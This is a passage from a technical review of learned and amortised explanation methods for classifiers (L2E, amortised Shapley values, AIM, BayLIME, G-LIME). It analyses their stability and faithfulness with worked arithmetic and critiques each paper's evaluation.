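Across the ranking and labelling versions, the student scored higher in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exceptions were KernelSHAP on CoLA in both versions and Deep SHAP on SST in the ranking version. The same three exceptions appear when Situ and colleagues choose neighbours by shared phrases instead of embeddings.

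The scores are low partly because only shared words count, and different documents share few words. For LIME on AG News, the average overlap between two lists of about 11 words rose from roughly 1.7 words to 2.4. On SST, several teachers and two of the students scored worse than random words.

Occlusion, gradients and LRP make no random draws, so they have no sampling noise to remove. Their students still improved on them in every comparison, sometimes by more than LIME's student improved on LIME, so this improvement must come from smoothing across documents. LIME's student could have improved through smoothing or through the removal of sampling noise. Situ and colleagues did not compare L2E with LIME averaged over many runs, which would have separated the two effects.

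A student could also raise its score by marking common words such as "the", which appear in nearly every document. Situ and colleagues tested this on longer film reviews by removing these words from the lists. LIME's overlap still rose from 0.93 to 1.97 and the gradient method's from 1.65 to 2.33, while occlusion's barely changed (2.46 to 2.48). So common words don't explain the gains, at least on that dataset.

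### Whether the student stayed faithful

One faithfulness test gives the classifier only the words in the explanation and checks whether it predicts the same class as for the full text. On SST, the predictions matched 34% of the time for the teacher, KernelSHAP, and 70% for the ranking version of the student. Random words reached 37%, so the teacher did no better than chance. Situ and colleagues suggest that 1,000 samples per review were too few for KernelSHAP, while the student could draw on all the training reviews. This fits the averaging argument, since thousands of runs can together contain a pattern even when each is nearly useless alone.

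With better teachers, the ranking version usually lost some faithfulness. Agreement on AG News fell from 94% to 89% for occlusion and from 100% to 96% for LIME, and on SST from 95% to 83% for LRP. The paper reports that such losses were not significant. The labelling version mostly stayed within a few points of its teacher or improved on it, except for LRP on CoLA, which dropped from 62% to 52%.

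On CoLA, the test provides almost no information about the ranking version. Every teacher and student scored between 63% and 67%, and random words scored 65%. The explanations are two or three words long, which is hardly enough to show whether a sentence is grammatical. The classifier gave the same answer for the teacher's words and the student's words in at least 98% of cases, so it probably gives one answer to nearly any fragment. Some of L2E's largest stability gains are on CoLA, and this test can't show whether those explanations are any good.

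The second test removes the words an explanation marks as important and measures how far the log-odds of the prediction fall. With the labelling version, L2E was never significantly worse than its teacher. The ranking version looks weaker. On AG News and SST, removing its words caused a smaller fall than removing the teacher's in nine of twelve comparisons. With LIME as the teacher on SST, the fall was 2.93 for L2E and 5.01 for LIME, so removing L2E's words typically divided the odds by about 19, compared with 150 for LIME's. The ranking version therefore involves a trade-off for some teachers, and labelling is probably the better version to start with.

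Situ and colleagues also experimented with film reviews in which people had marked the words that justify the rating. They trained a classifier to answer "neutral" when those words were missing, which gives some reason to expect that it relies on them. With occlusion as the teacher, the student found 92% of the marked words in positive reviews, up from 42%. But only 10% of the words it selected were marked, so by these averages it selected about nine times as many words as the annotators did. After discarding all words that no annotator had marked, its overlap between similar reviews was 5.86, close to the annotators' own 5.83. Any list that contains nearly every marked word would score close to the annotators after that filter.

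Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024) object in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* that an explainer trained by imitation can only be as good as its teacher. The KernelSHAP result on SST shows that such an explainer can be better than a single run of its teacher. The teacher's average explanation is a more plausible limit, and the objection holds for that. Pan and colleagues avoid imitation by rewarding their network for finding small sets of features with which the model still gives a high output. AIM, which learns the attributions and the sampling together, also needs no teacher. However, explainers trained directly on the model's predictions can learn to encode the prediction in their choice of features.

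### When the model keeps changing

A student learns to explain one model, so it becomes outdated when that model is retrained. *Lifelong Explainer for Lifelong Learners* (Situ, Maruf and colleagues, 2021) adapted L2E to a sentiment classifier that learned ten categories of Amazon reviews one after another. Each time the classifier moved to a new category, the student trained on the new reviews and a few stored ones from earlier categories. The teacher was rerun on the stored reviews because the updated classifier might rely on different words.

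With LRP as the teacher and refreshed explanations for replay, removing the student's positive words after the tenth category lowered the log-odds by 3.98. Replaying the old explanations instead gave a drop of 3.63, no better than the 3.65 without replay. Refreshing the explanations made less difference to stability. The overlap between similar reviews was 26.1 with refreshed explanations, 25.5 with old ones and 25.7 without replay, with error margins of about 0.7.

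The students of LRP and LIME were each more stable than their own teachers. LRP and its student gave more stable explanations than LIME and its student but were consistently less faithful, so choosing a teacher by stability would have meant choosing the less faithful one.

### Amortised Shapley values for text

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, trained a student model to predict Shapley values for BERT classifiers. Amortising means doing the expensive computation once, during training, and using the result for every later explanation. They first measured how repeatable KernelSHAP was on 500 restaurant reviews, using five random seeds. With 200 samples, two runs shared about one of their top five words. Yang and colleagues write that the scores settle only beyond 2,000 samples, and even with 8,000 they still varied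 considerably. The scores were less stable for longer texts.

They therefore chose a slower teacher, Shapley value sampling, which adds the words in 25 random orders and averages the changes in the output. The student is a BERT encoder with one linear layer on top, trained with a squared loss, so the averaging argument applies to it. The table gives the rank correlation between runs, the rank correlation with the teacher and the time per review.

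| Explainer | Between runs | With the teacher | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 0.51 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 0.70 | 123 |
| Shapley value sampling (the teacher) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 184 |
| Trained explainer | 1 | 0.61 | under 0.05 |

The student ranked the words better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples and took less than 0.01 seconds for every six seconds KernelSHAP needed. On MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the student did less well. Its correlation with the teacher was 0.42, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. On the restaurant data, about 5,000 training reviews were enough for good results, though each review still took three minutes of computing time.

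The paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.0000045 for the student on the restaurant reviews. This can't be on the same scale as the 0.0066 it reports between two runs of the teacher. The mean squared difference between two independent runs is twice the variance of a single run, so no student could get much below 0.0033 when compared with a fresh noisy run. Yang and colleagues advise readers to rely on the rank correlation.

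Once trained, the student makes no random draws, so its rankings for the same input correlate at 1 between runs. Its training is still random, however. When Yang and colleagues retrained it on the same data with different seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.76 on the restaurant reviews and 0.77 on MNLI. When they trained each student on a different random tenth of the data, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.45. A bank that trains one explainer and keeps it will not notice this variation, but a regulator who trains another to check the bank's results may get noticeably different rankings. Yang and colleagues did not test similar inputs, so their results show that a trained student gives the same explanation each time for the same input, but not whether it gives similar explanations for similar inputs.

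Because a student can miss rare words, they also propose local adaptation. It starts from the student's explanation of a review and adds the results of a few random orders computed on that review. With two orders, the correlation with the teacher was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone and 0.61 for the student alone. With five orders the advantage over sampling alone was down to 0.71 against 0.69. (The published algorithm divides the total by the number of orders without counting the student's contribution. This inflates the attributions but leaves the ranking unchanged.)

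Adapting the student's explanation to a particular input also brings back some sampling noise, so the result varies between runs. If the student's explanation counts as one order and the user adds two sampled orders, the blend has $(2/3)^2$, or 44%, of the variance of the two orders alone.

### Detecting inputs that the student handles badly

Local adaptation uses the same amount of computation on every input. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) reserves it for inputs where the student is likely to be wrong. In one example, a classifier rated a pizza review as negative. Unlike a slower explainer, the student missed "not amazing" and marked "Better than".

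They propose two warning signs. For "deep uncertainty", they train the student several times with different seeds (20 in their experiments) and measure how much the attributions for an input vary. This variation shows where the training data allowed different answers, but it doesn't detect errors inherited from the teacher, because those appear in all 20 copies. For "learned uncertainty", they train another network to predict the squared difference between the student's explanation and a sampled one. By the averaging argument, that difference includes the run variance of the sampled explanation, so a high value may mean only that sampling is noisy for that input.

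Both signs worked well. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues kept only the half of the inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the student's mean squared error fell from 0.014 to 0.003 on census data and from 0.11 to 0.07 on restaurant reviews.

The remaining inputs get a blend of two explanations,

$$\lambda\, g(x) + (1-\lambda)\, e(x),$$

where $g(x)$ comes from the student and $e(x)$ from sampling. If the student's squared error is $E$, the sampling variance is $V$, and the sampled explanation is unbiased, the best weight is $\lambda = V/(V+E)$. With $E = 0.04$ and $V = 0.12$, the student gets a weight of 0.75 and the blend has an error of 0.03, lower than either explanation alone. The paper estimates $\lambda$ from data for groups of inputs with similar uncertainty. Simply replacing the student's explanation with a sampled one made the results worse on two of the four datasets, because sampling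 was less accurate than the student there. The blend improved all four.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test stability across similar inputs either, and their rule could make it worse for some inputs. Two nearly identical reviews may fall on opposite sides of the uncertainty threshold, so that one gets the student's explanation and the other a noisy blend, even if the classifier treats them alike. A weight that changed gradually with uncertainty would avoid this jump.

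### Large language models

All the text classifiers in these tests belong to the BERT family, including those that Monteiro Paes and colleagues call large language models. The chapter on amortised Shapley values in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeats the earlier BERT study. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns attributions for current language models such as Llama and Qwen, but it assigns them to internal components instead of input words. A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 of whether a trained explainer for a large language model gives similar inputs similar explanations.

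Such a test would have to fix more choices than the tests on classifiers did. A generative model produces a sequence, so the tester must decide whether to explain one token, the probability of the whole answer or its correctness. The features could be tokens, sentences, retrieved documents or the examples in a prompt, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that the same method gives different attributions depending on whether the words the model has already generated can receive credit. Two explanations that differ on any of these choices explain different things, and the test would count the distance between them as instability.

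The gains on BERT may also be larger than those on newer models. In the enterprise study of perturbed text, explanations of decoder models were much more stable than those of BERT and RoBERTa, so a trained explainer would have less instability to remove.

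## AIM: learning the attributions and the sampling together

AIM learns from the black-box model's outputs on partly masked inputs, whereas L2E imitates a teacher. AIM also learns which words to mask at the same time. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), combines LIME's linear surrogate with networks trained on the whole dataset. They expect this shared training to give similar inputs similar explanations, and they credit it for AIM's stability scores, which were the best in their comparison. However, their experiments don't show that shared training was the reason.

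### The explainer, the selector and the approximator

AIM trains three networks together. One of them, the explainer, takes a text of $d$ words and outputs a matrix $W_x$ with a row for each word and a column for each class. To explain a prediction, AIM takes the column for the predicted class and lists the words with the largest weights. The other columns explain the other classes without extra computation.

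The matrix is also a surrogate. AIM adds up the rows of the words that remain in a masked copy, and a softmax turns the class totals into probabilities. Suppose "great" in a film review has a weight of 2.0 for positive and 0.1 for negative, while "boring" has weights of 0 and 1.5. With both words present, the totals are 2.0 and 1.6, so the probability of positive is 60%. Without "great", the totals are 0 and 1.5, and the probability of positive falls to 18%. AIM's explainer produces this surrogate for any review in one pass.

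AIM replaces LIME's random masking with the selector, which gives each word $i$ a probability $\pi^i$ of being kept in a masked copy. Vo and colleagues argue that only a tiny share of the $2^d$ possible copies preserve the model's original prediction, so a linear surrogate learns little from a limited, uniformly random sample of them.

The approximator receives only the words that remain in a copy and estimates what the black-box model predicted for the full text. AIM uses it only during training, to train the selector to identify the words the prediction depends on.

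### The losses and the relaxed switches

The explainer's loss compares the surrogate with the black-box model on the masked copies:

$$\mathcal L_1 = \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{\tilde z}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\tilde y,\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_x^\top \tilde z)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the list of switches that shows which words remain, $\tilde y$ is the class the model predicts for the masked copy, and CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the surrogate assigns to $\tilde y$. If the model classifies the review as negative without "great", the loss is 0.20. If it still classifies the review as positive, the loss is 1.70. Unlike LIME, AIM uses only the predicted class, so a copy the model rates as 51% positive counts the same as one it rates as 99% positive.

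The selector's loss is

$$\mathcal L_2 = \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{\tilde z}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ G(\tilde z \odot x)\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the model's prediction for the full text, $G$ is the approximator and $\tilde z \odot x$ is the masked text. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the remaining words and the prediction, which measures how much knowing the words reduces uncertainty about it. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, but the approximator provides a lower limit, since it can't guess the prediction well unless the words contain information about it.

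AIM minimises the two losses together with a sparsity term:

$$\mathcal L_1 + \alpha\,\mathcal L_2 + \beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\|W_x\|_{2,1}.$$

The last norm, as usually defined, is the sum of the lengths of the matrix's rows. It pushes whole rows to zero, which removes an unhelpful word for every class at once.

An on/off switch has no gradient, so training could not tell the selector which way to move its probabilities. AIM therefore uses the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which makes each switch a number between 0 and 1:

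$$\tilde z^i = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\Big(-\big(\log\frac{\pi^i}{1-\pi^i} + G_1 - G_0\big)/\tau\Big)}, \qquad G_t = -\log(-\log u_t),$$

with each $u_t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose the selector keeps "great" with probability 0.8. At AIM's temperature of $\tau = 0.2$, the switch is 0.999 if the two noise terms are equal, 0.87 if $G_1$ is lower by 1 and 0.04 if it is lower by 2. At a temperature of 1, the same draws would give 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35. A low temperature thus keeps most switches close to 0 or 1, and at any temperature the switch ends up above one half in exactly 80% of draws.

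A switch at 0.87 partly masks a word instead of deleting it, which requires access to the word's embedding inside the model. Someone who can only submit text would have to round each switch to 0 or 1 before each query. That seems feasible, because $\mathcal L_1$ requires only the model's predicted class and no gradient through the model.

The objective as written does not limit how many words the selector keeps, because the sparsity term applies only to the matrix. If the selector kept every word, the approximator would receive the full text, every copy would equal the original, and the explainer could satisfy $\mathcal L_1$ with any matrix that gives the right class. Vo and colleagues rely on the random draws to keep the copies varied, so anyone who trains AIM should check what share of the words the selector keeps.

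### The methods in the comparison

Vo and colleagues compared AIM with LIME and three other explainers, including L2X. *Learning to Explain: An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Model Interpretation* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X. Its title is almost the same as that of the L2E paper, but it describes a different method. Like AIM, L2X trains a selector and an approximator across the dataset, but it has no weight matrix. Its selector picks a fixed number of features, K, and those features are the explanation.

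A user who wants a different K has to train L2X again, and the new version may rank words differently. In one review of a dance show, the version trained for five words chose "amazing", the version for ten left it out, and the version for twenty ranked it ninth. AIM's training doesn't involve K, so its top five words are always among its top ten.

*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents VIBI, which resembles L2X but adds a penalty that encourages brief explanations. VIBI aims to select features that contain as much information as possible about the model's decision and as little as possible about the rest of the input.

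FI works on one input at a time. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, add noise to the input and combine the model's gradients at the noisy copies. The noise follows the covariance of the data, which records how features vary together within a class, so FI uses global information without training an explainer. This information can greatly change how FI ranks features. On images, the correlation between FI's rankings and those of a SmoothGrad variant was 0.95 without the covariance and 0.13 with it.

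### The stability test

The test simplifies the one Situ and colleagues used for L2E. For each test document, Vo and colleagues choose 20 neighbours from the other test documents with the same predicted label: the ten closest by BERT embedding and the ten that share the most words with it. They remove stopwords, such as "the" and "to", from each explainer's top ten words, then average the overlap (IoU) between the document's list and each neighbour's.

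The datasets were film reviews (IMDB), social-media posts classified for hate speech (HateXplain) and news articles (AG News). The black-box models were small by today's standards: a recurrent network for the reviews, a recurrent network with one Transformer layer for the posts, and a convolutional network for the news. Faithfulness is again the share of predictions that stay the same when the model receives only the listed words.

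| Dataset | Measure | AIM | L2X | LIME | VIBI | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IoU (%) | 6.11 | 4.50 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 3.04 |
| | Faithfulness (%) | 99.62 | 84.80 | 79.00 | 56.80 | 71.70 |
| | Time (minutes) | 11 | 7 | 551 | 8 | 311 |
| HateXplain | IoU (%) | 6.66 | 3.42 | 4.40 | 2.37 | 3.04 |
| | Faithfulness (%) | 92.98 | 75.32 | 80.56 | 67.25 | 66.28 |
| | Time (minutes) | 3 | 2 | 222 | 2 | 162 |
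| AG News | IoU (%) | 6.48 | 6.01 | 3.52 | 1.68 | 3.18 |
| | Faithfulness (%) | 97.92 | 90.13 | 86.64 | 66.58 | 76.10 |
| | Time (minutes) | 11 | 22 | 137 | 15 | 30 |

The paper labels these times "training times", but LIME and FI train nothing in advance, so their figures are presumably the time taken to compute explanations.

AIM has the highest overlap and faithfulness on every dataset, though its lead over L2X in overlap on AG News is small (6.48 against 6.01, with an error margin of 0.45 for L2X). It is unclear what the error margins measure, because the results table gives averages over five training runs, but according to an appendix the stability test used only the most faithful run of each explainer. For images and tabular data, the paper reports faithfulness but not stability.

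A faithfulness of 99.62% doesn't prove that the ten words AIM picks drove the model's original prediction, because AIM can usually also find ten words that lead the model to the other class. When Vo and colleagues had AIM explain the same class for every IMDB review, its words led the model to that class about 98% of the time for one class and 99% for the other. Most reviews therefore contain, for each class, ten words that would lead the model to predict it.

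The deletion test is stronger evidence. Removing AIM's ten words from the reviews lowered the log-odds of the prediction by 7.53, so the odds typically fell by a factor of about 1,900. Removing LIME's words lowered the log-odds by 2.25, a factor of about 9 in the odds.

People also guessed sentiment more accurately from AIM's words. Thirty students guessed the sentiment of 50 reviews from the ten words alone. Excluding the reviews they couldn't decide on, they were right 90% of the time with AIM, 84% with LIME and 83% with L2X. L2X did no better than LIME here, although its overlap on IMDB was three times as high.

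### Whether training across inputs explains the scores

Training an explainer across the whole dataset is not enough to make its explanations stable. VIBI and L2X are both trained this way, yet VIBI scores below LIME on all three datasets and L2X scores below it on HateXplain.

VIBI is a weak counterexample, however, because it barely worked in these experiments. Its faithfulness on IMDB stayed between 55% and 57% at all 18 settings that Vo and colleagues tried, and uninformative words should score about 50% because the two classes are equally common. Removing the words VIBI selected hardly changed the model's confidence. Its scores show that shared training doesn't guarantee stability, but they are little evidence of how a version that had learned its task would behave. L2X's result on HateXplain is stronger evidence, since L2X was clearly picking up part of what the model used.

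Faithfulness predicts the stability scores better than shared training does. On AG News, the five explainers rank in the same order by faithfulness as by overlap. On each of the other two datasets, the two rankings differ only by one swap of adjacent places. A simple explanation would be that the model relies on similar words in similar documents, so an explainer that finds those words will repeat them. AIM would then be stable because it is accurate, and shared training would matter only insofar as it improved accuracy. Five explainers are too few to establish this, but the rankings fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the paper's.

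FI may have been at a disadvantage on HateXplain because the classifier contains a Transformer layer. Gat and colleagues found that FI gave almost the same score to every word when the model was a Transformer.

### Problems with the overlap score

Two lists of ten different words with an overlap of 6% share about one word. In the tests of L2E, human annotations overlapped about as much across similar film reviews, but so did randomly chosen words on AG News. Neither result is a proper reference for AIM, because list lengths, neighbours and the treatment of stopwords all differed. Vo and colleagues include no random baseline of their own.

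Removing stopwords also shortens LIME's lists more than AIM's, which gives LIME's fewer chances to match. On IMDB, about 37% of LIME's words were stopwords or punctuation, compared with 8% of AIM's, so roughly six of LIME's ten words remained and nine of AIM's. If overlap grows in proportion to list length, as it would for random words, giving LIME lists as long as AIM's would raise its scores to about 2.1 on IMDB, 5.7 on HateXplain and 4.8 on AG News. AIM would still lead on all three datasets, but its advantage on HateXplain would shrink by more than half.

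Repeated words complicate this correction. AIM can list every occurrence of a word, while LIME lists each word once. For one negative review, AIM's list has "worst" three times, "plot", "acting" and four stopwords. Removing the stopwords leaves three different words, while LIME's list for the same review has seven. Suppose each explainer's list for a neighbouring review has the same number of different words and shares only "worst". If the score counts each word once, AIM's overlap is 1/5, or 20%, and LIME's is 1/13, or 8%. Taking the top ten different content words from every explainer would be fairer.

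The neighbours may not be very similar either. AG News had 1,520 test articles in four classes, so each article has around 380 candidates if the classes are about equally large. The tenth-closest could easily be about something else. An explainer could then score well by marking the usual vocabulary of each class, such as "great" and "best" in positive reviews. Computing the same overlap for distant documents with the same label would test this. If that overlap is nearly as high, the test measures shared class vocabulary rather than the stability of explanations across similar inputs.

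AIM's architecture makes this a serious possibility. The appendix describes the text explainer as an embedding layer followed by three dense layers, and mentions nothing that combines information from different words. If the dense layers process each word separately, "great" will get the same weights in every review, even after "not". The explainer would then in effect be one sentiment dictionary for the whole dataset, and its stability would follow from its design. But the paper says that the explainer considers all features together, so the dense layers may take the whole text at once. The published code can show which is correct.

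### What the ablations isolate

Vo and colleagues also trained reduced versions of AIM on IMDB to see which parts it needs:

| Version | Faithfulness (%) | Stopwords and punctuation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AIM | 99.62 | 8.22 |
| Full AIM, words ranked by the selector's probabilities | 80.23 | 22.72 |
| Selector and approximator only | 80.71 | 26.48 |
| Explainer only, with uniformly random copies | 61.66 | 29.77 |

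The last version comes closest to testing shared training. It keeps the network trained across all reviews but replaces the learned sampling with random masking like LIME's. Its faithfulness was 61.66%, well below the 79.00% for LIME, which explains each review separately. So shared training without a good sampler did not help here, and much of AIM's advantage seems to depend on the sampler.

This comparison is confounded because LIME also used 5,000 copies per review, distance weights and the model's probabilities instead of its predicted classes. The ablations don't report overlap either, so they can't show how stability changed.

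Tan and colleagues showed for images that drawing copies differently can also make LIME more repeatable, without training on other inputs. LIME's noise probably lowered its overlap with AIM's test as well, since its faithfulness on IMDB was still rising with the number of copies when Vo and colleagues stopped at 5,000 because of the computing time.

LIME may also have been tested on fewer reviews. Its faithfulness on IMDB was a whole-number percentage at each of the five kernel widths (67, 79, 74, 69 and 70), which would be unlikely with 5,000 test reviews and suggests a sample of about 100.

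### An experiment that would separate the causes

A tester could isolate the effect of the shared explainer by comparing it with per-instance fits given exactly the same evidence. After training AIM, the tester would freeze its selector, draw, say, 1,000 masked copies of each test document, and fit a separate weight matrix to each document's copies, using the same loss and sparsity term. The tester would then compare the overlap for these fits with that of the trained explainer, and neither the sampler nor the loss could account for a difference.

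The frozen selector has itself learned from the whole dataset, so both fits would still use some global information. Repeating the comparison with uniformly random copies would remove it:

| | Uniformly random copies | Copies from the trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate fit for each document** | No global information | Global information in the sampling only |
| **One explainer for all documents** | Global information in the explainer only | Full AIM |

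Training the selector on one document at a time would not work with AIM's loss. The model's prediction for a single document is a constant, so the approximator could learn to output it without using any of the words.

Training the explainer on 250, 2,500 and 25,000 reviews would further test whether information from other reviews stabilises the explanations. If it does, the overlap should rise with the size of the training set. Faithfulness will probably rise too, so the tester should compare versions with similar results in the deletion test. The tester should also run both the separate fits and the trained explainer with several seeds.

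The GitHub repository isVy08/AIM contains the explainer's code and an evaluation script, and links to the processed datasets and the black-box models' predictions. The scripts for the older baselines need TensorFlow 1.15, released in 2019, so rerunning L2X and VIBI may take more work than rerunning AIM. A limited search found no independent replication of the stability results.

Later work also trains explainers this way, but with other goals. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) learns a continuous mask on the embeddings, similar to AIM's relaxed switches, for a model that classifies DNA sequences. Its conclusions are about the classifier's accuracy when the mask hides parts of the input, and the time needed to train and run the explainer.

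## Pulling each local fit towards a global explanation

An explainer can also use the whole dataset without training a network like AIM's. It can fit a separate surrogate for each input, as LIME does, and then pull the coefficients towards a global explanation, such as each feature's average weight over many inputs. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Shrinkage brings the explanations of similar inputs closer together even when the global explanation is wrong.

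### What averaging does to stability and error

Suppose two similar loan applicants have true income weights of 0.60 and 0.56, and LIME estimates each with a standard error of 0.20. The expected squared gap between the estimates is $0.04^2 + 2 \times 0.20^2 = 0.0816$, so the typical gap is 0.286, about seven times the true one. If the explainer averages each estimate equally with the same global weight, the typical gap halves to 0.143. The value of the global weight doesn't affect this result, because it cancels when we subtract one explanation from the other.

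The error does depend on it. If the global weight $g$ has a share $s$ in the average, the true weight is $\theta$ and the standard error is $\sigma$, the mean squared error is

$$s^2 (g-\theta)^2 + (1-s)^2 \sigma^2.$$

For the first applicant, it is 0.04 without averaging. Averaging lowers it to 0.0125 if the global weight is 0.50, but raises it to 0.0725 if the global weight is 0.10. A stability test would show the same improvement in both cases.

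The same improvement would appear if the global weight were zero, which would just halve every attribution. Any score based on raw distances, such as the Lipschitz ratio or coefficient inconsistency, has this weakness. Top-K overlap is harder to improve this way, because halving all the attributions leaves the ranking unchanged. But a strong enough pull towards any global ranking will make all the top-K lists the same.

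Averaging shrinks real differences as well as noise. If the true weights were 0.60 and 0.10 because the model treats the two applicants differently, the averaged weights would differ by only 0.25 on average.

In this example, half-and-half averaging reduces the error only if the global weight is within 0.35 ($\sqrt3$ standard errors) of the true one. This range narrows as the local estimate improves. With 16 times as many samples, the standard error would be 0.05, and averaging with even the good global weight of 0.50 would raise the error from 0.0025 to 0.0031. The global explanation should therefore make up a smaller share of the average as the number of local samples grows.

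### BayLIME: a prior worth a number of samples

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, get this behaviour from Bayesian linear regression. Before looking at any perturbed copies, BayLIME assumes that the coefficients follow a normal distribution centred on a prior explanation $\mu_0$, with precision $\lambda$ (one divided by the variance). It then updates this distribution using the copies. With one numerical feature and the same distance weight $w_c$ for all $n$ copies, the new estimate is approximately

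$$\mu_n = s\,\mu_0 + (1-s)\,\hat\beta, \qquad s = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha n w_c},$$

where $s$ is the prior's share, $\hat\beta$ is the ordinary regression estimate and $\alpha$ is the precision of the model's outputs around the surrogate. The prior counts as $\lambda$ extra samples. If $\lambda$ is 200 and the other two constants are 1, the prior gets half the weight with 200 copies and a sixth with 1,000. The version for many features is the same average in matrix form.

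Tan and colleagues found that LIME's distance weights can be extremely small for images. With weights that small and a fixed $\alpha$, the formula would return the prior almost unchanged, however many copies the user generated.

Zhao and colleagues obtain priors by averaging LIME's explanations of similar cases, setting $\lambda$ from the number of cases, by using the output of Grad-CAM, or by using a tool that looks for hidden triggers in a network. Only the first method uses explanations of other inputs. Grad-CAM explains the same image as BayLIME, so it adds evidence about that image but doesn't link its explanation to those of similar images.

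To test repeatability, they explained Boston house-price cases 200 times each and used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). LIME's agreement was very low with fewer than about 200 copies, and BayLIME with a prior of zero did no better. An informative prior, the average over similar cases, raised agreement, and raised it more at $\lambda/\alpha = 200$ than at 20.

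Adding samples can temporarily make BayLIME less repeatable. In the one-feature case with $w_c = 1$ and $r = \lambda/\alpha$, the variance between runs is proportional to

$$\frac{n}{(n+r)^2},$$

which is largest at $n = r$, where the prior and the copies have equal weight. With $r = 200$, going from 20 copies to 200 roughly triples the variance, although it stays well below LIME's. With very few copies, BayLIME mostly repeats its prior, and with very many, the regression estimate itself is steady. Zhao and colleagues saw such a dip in agreement in their plots. Good repeatability at a small sample size is therefore no sign that the sample was large enough.

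Their second test varied LIME's kernel width. They drew 5,000 pairs of widths, explained the same case with both widths in each pair, and divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference in width. The median ratio was clearly lower with an informative prior. The prior does not depend on the width, but a wider kernel gives the copies more weight and so reduces the prior's influence on the explanation. If the prior and the copies imply different explanations, changing the width will still move the result from one towards the other.

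Neither test compares similar inputs. The cancellation in the loan example suggests that BayLIME would do well on raw distances between neighbours' explanations, at least if both neighbours had nearly the same prior and the same number of copies. This would be true even with a poor prior, because it follows from the arithmetic.

The evidence on faithfulness is more reassuring, though it comes from the other two kinds of prior. With Grad-CAM as the prior, BayLIME's rankings of image patches did better than those of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM itself when the researchers removed or restored patches in order of importance. The advantage was clearest at 100 to 400 copies. In another experiment, they explained networks with a hidden trigger, a small pattern in the image that forces a wrong prediction. These are the average overlaps between the highlighted area and the real trigger over 500 images:

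| Source of the explanation | BadNet attack | TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

The gains over LIME are small. In the paper's BadNet example, the prior missed the trigger but was very close to it, which may be why a prior with no overlap still helped.

Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They reply that a prior is evidence, which it would be unwise to discard without a sound reason. This is a fair defence of using priors, but the formula offers little protection against a bad one. With fixed $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, the prior keeps the same share of the average however strongly the new copies contradict it. A user can check for a contradiction before averaging. In the loan example, a global weight of 0.10 is 2.5 standard errors away from a typical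 estimate of 0.60, whereas 0.50 is only half a standard error away.

### G-LIME: adding sparsity to the pull

BayLIME shrinks every coefficient but doesn't select features. *G-LIME* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines a global prior with feature selection. It first computes a global explanation of the model from a whole dataset, such as the training set. For each new input, it then fits a surrogate that balances closeness to this global explanation against sparsity. (Tan and colleagues' GLIME is a different method, which changes how LIME draws its copies.)

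The fit is a modified elastic net. An ordinary elastic net combines ridge regression's penalty on squared coefficients with Lasso's penalty on their absolute size. Measuring the first penalty from the global explanation $w_G$ instead of from zero gives an objective of the form

$$\min_w\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\big(f(z) - w^\top z'\big)^2 + \lambda_2\,\|w - w_G\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\|w\|_1.$$

For uncorrelated features on a suitable common scale, a positive coefficient becomes $(b + \lambda_2 g - \lambda_1/2)/(1+\lambda_2)$, or zero if that is negative, where $b$ is the local estimate and $g$ is the global weight. With $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, an income weight with $b = 0.60$ and $g = 0.50$ becomes 0.50, and a feature with $b = 0.06$ and $g = 0.02$ gets a weight of zero. But a feature with no local effect and a global weight of 0.50 gets an attribution of 0.20, so the prior can make the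 explanation include a feature the model isn't using for this applicant.

G-LIME uses least angle regression (LARS) to trace how the solution changes as the penalty $\lambda_1$ varies, rather than fixing one value. When the penalty is strong enough, every coefficient is zero. As it weakens, features enter the model one after another, and G-LIME ranks them in that order. In the uncorrelated case, they enter in order of $b + \lambda_2 g$. Suppose debt has a local estimate of 0.30 and a global weight of 0.10, while age has 0.25 and 0.40. LIME would rank debt first, while G-LIME would rank age first if $\lambda_2$ is greater than 1/6.

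Images need an extra step to match up their patches. InterpretDL, a software library that includes code by the G-LIME team, does this by sorting patches into clusters. It runs LIME on many images, then averages the weights for each combination of class and cluster. In a new image, each patch gets its prior from its cluster. This lets the explainer share information between images, but a slight change to an image may move a patch into another cluster and so change its prior abruptly.

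The stored averages also lose the signs of the weights. One option averages their absolute values, and another averages their squares after dividing by the total absolute weight in the image, so a kind of patch that usually counts against a class gets a positive global weight. If the fit pulls coefficients towards these values, it will pull that patch's attribution in the wrong direction.

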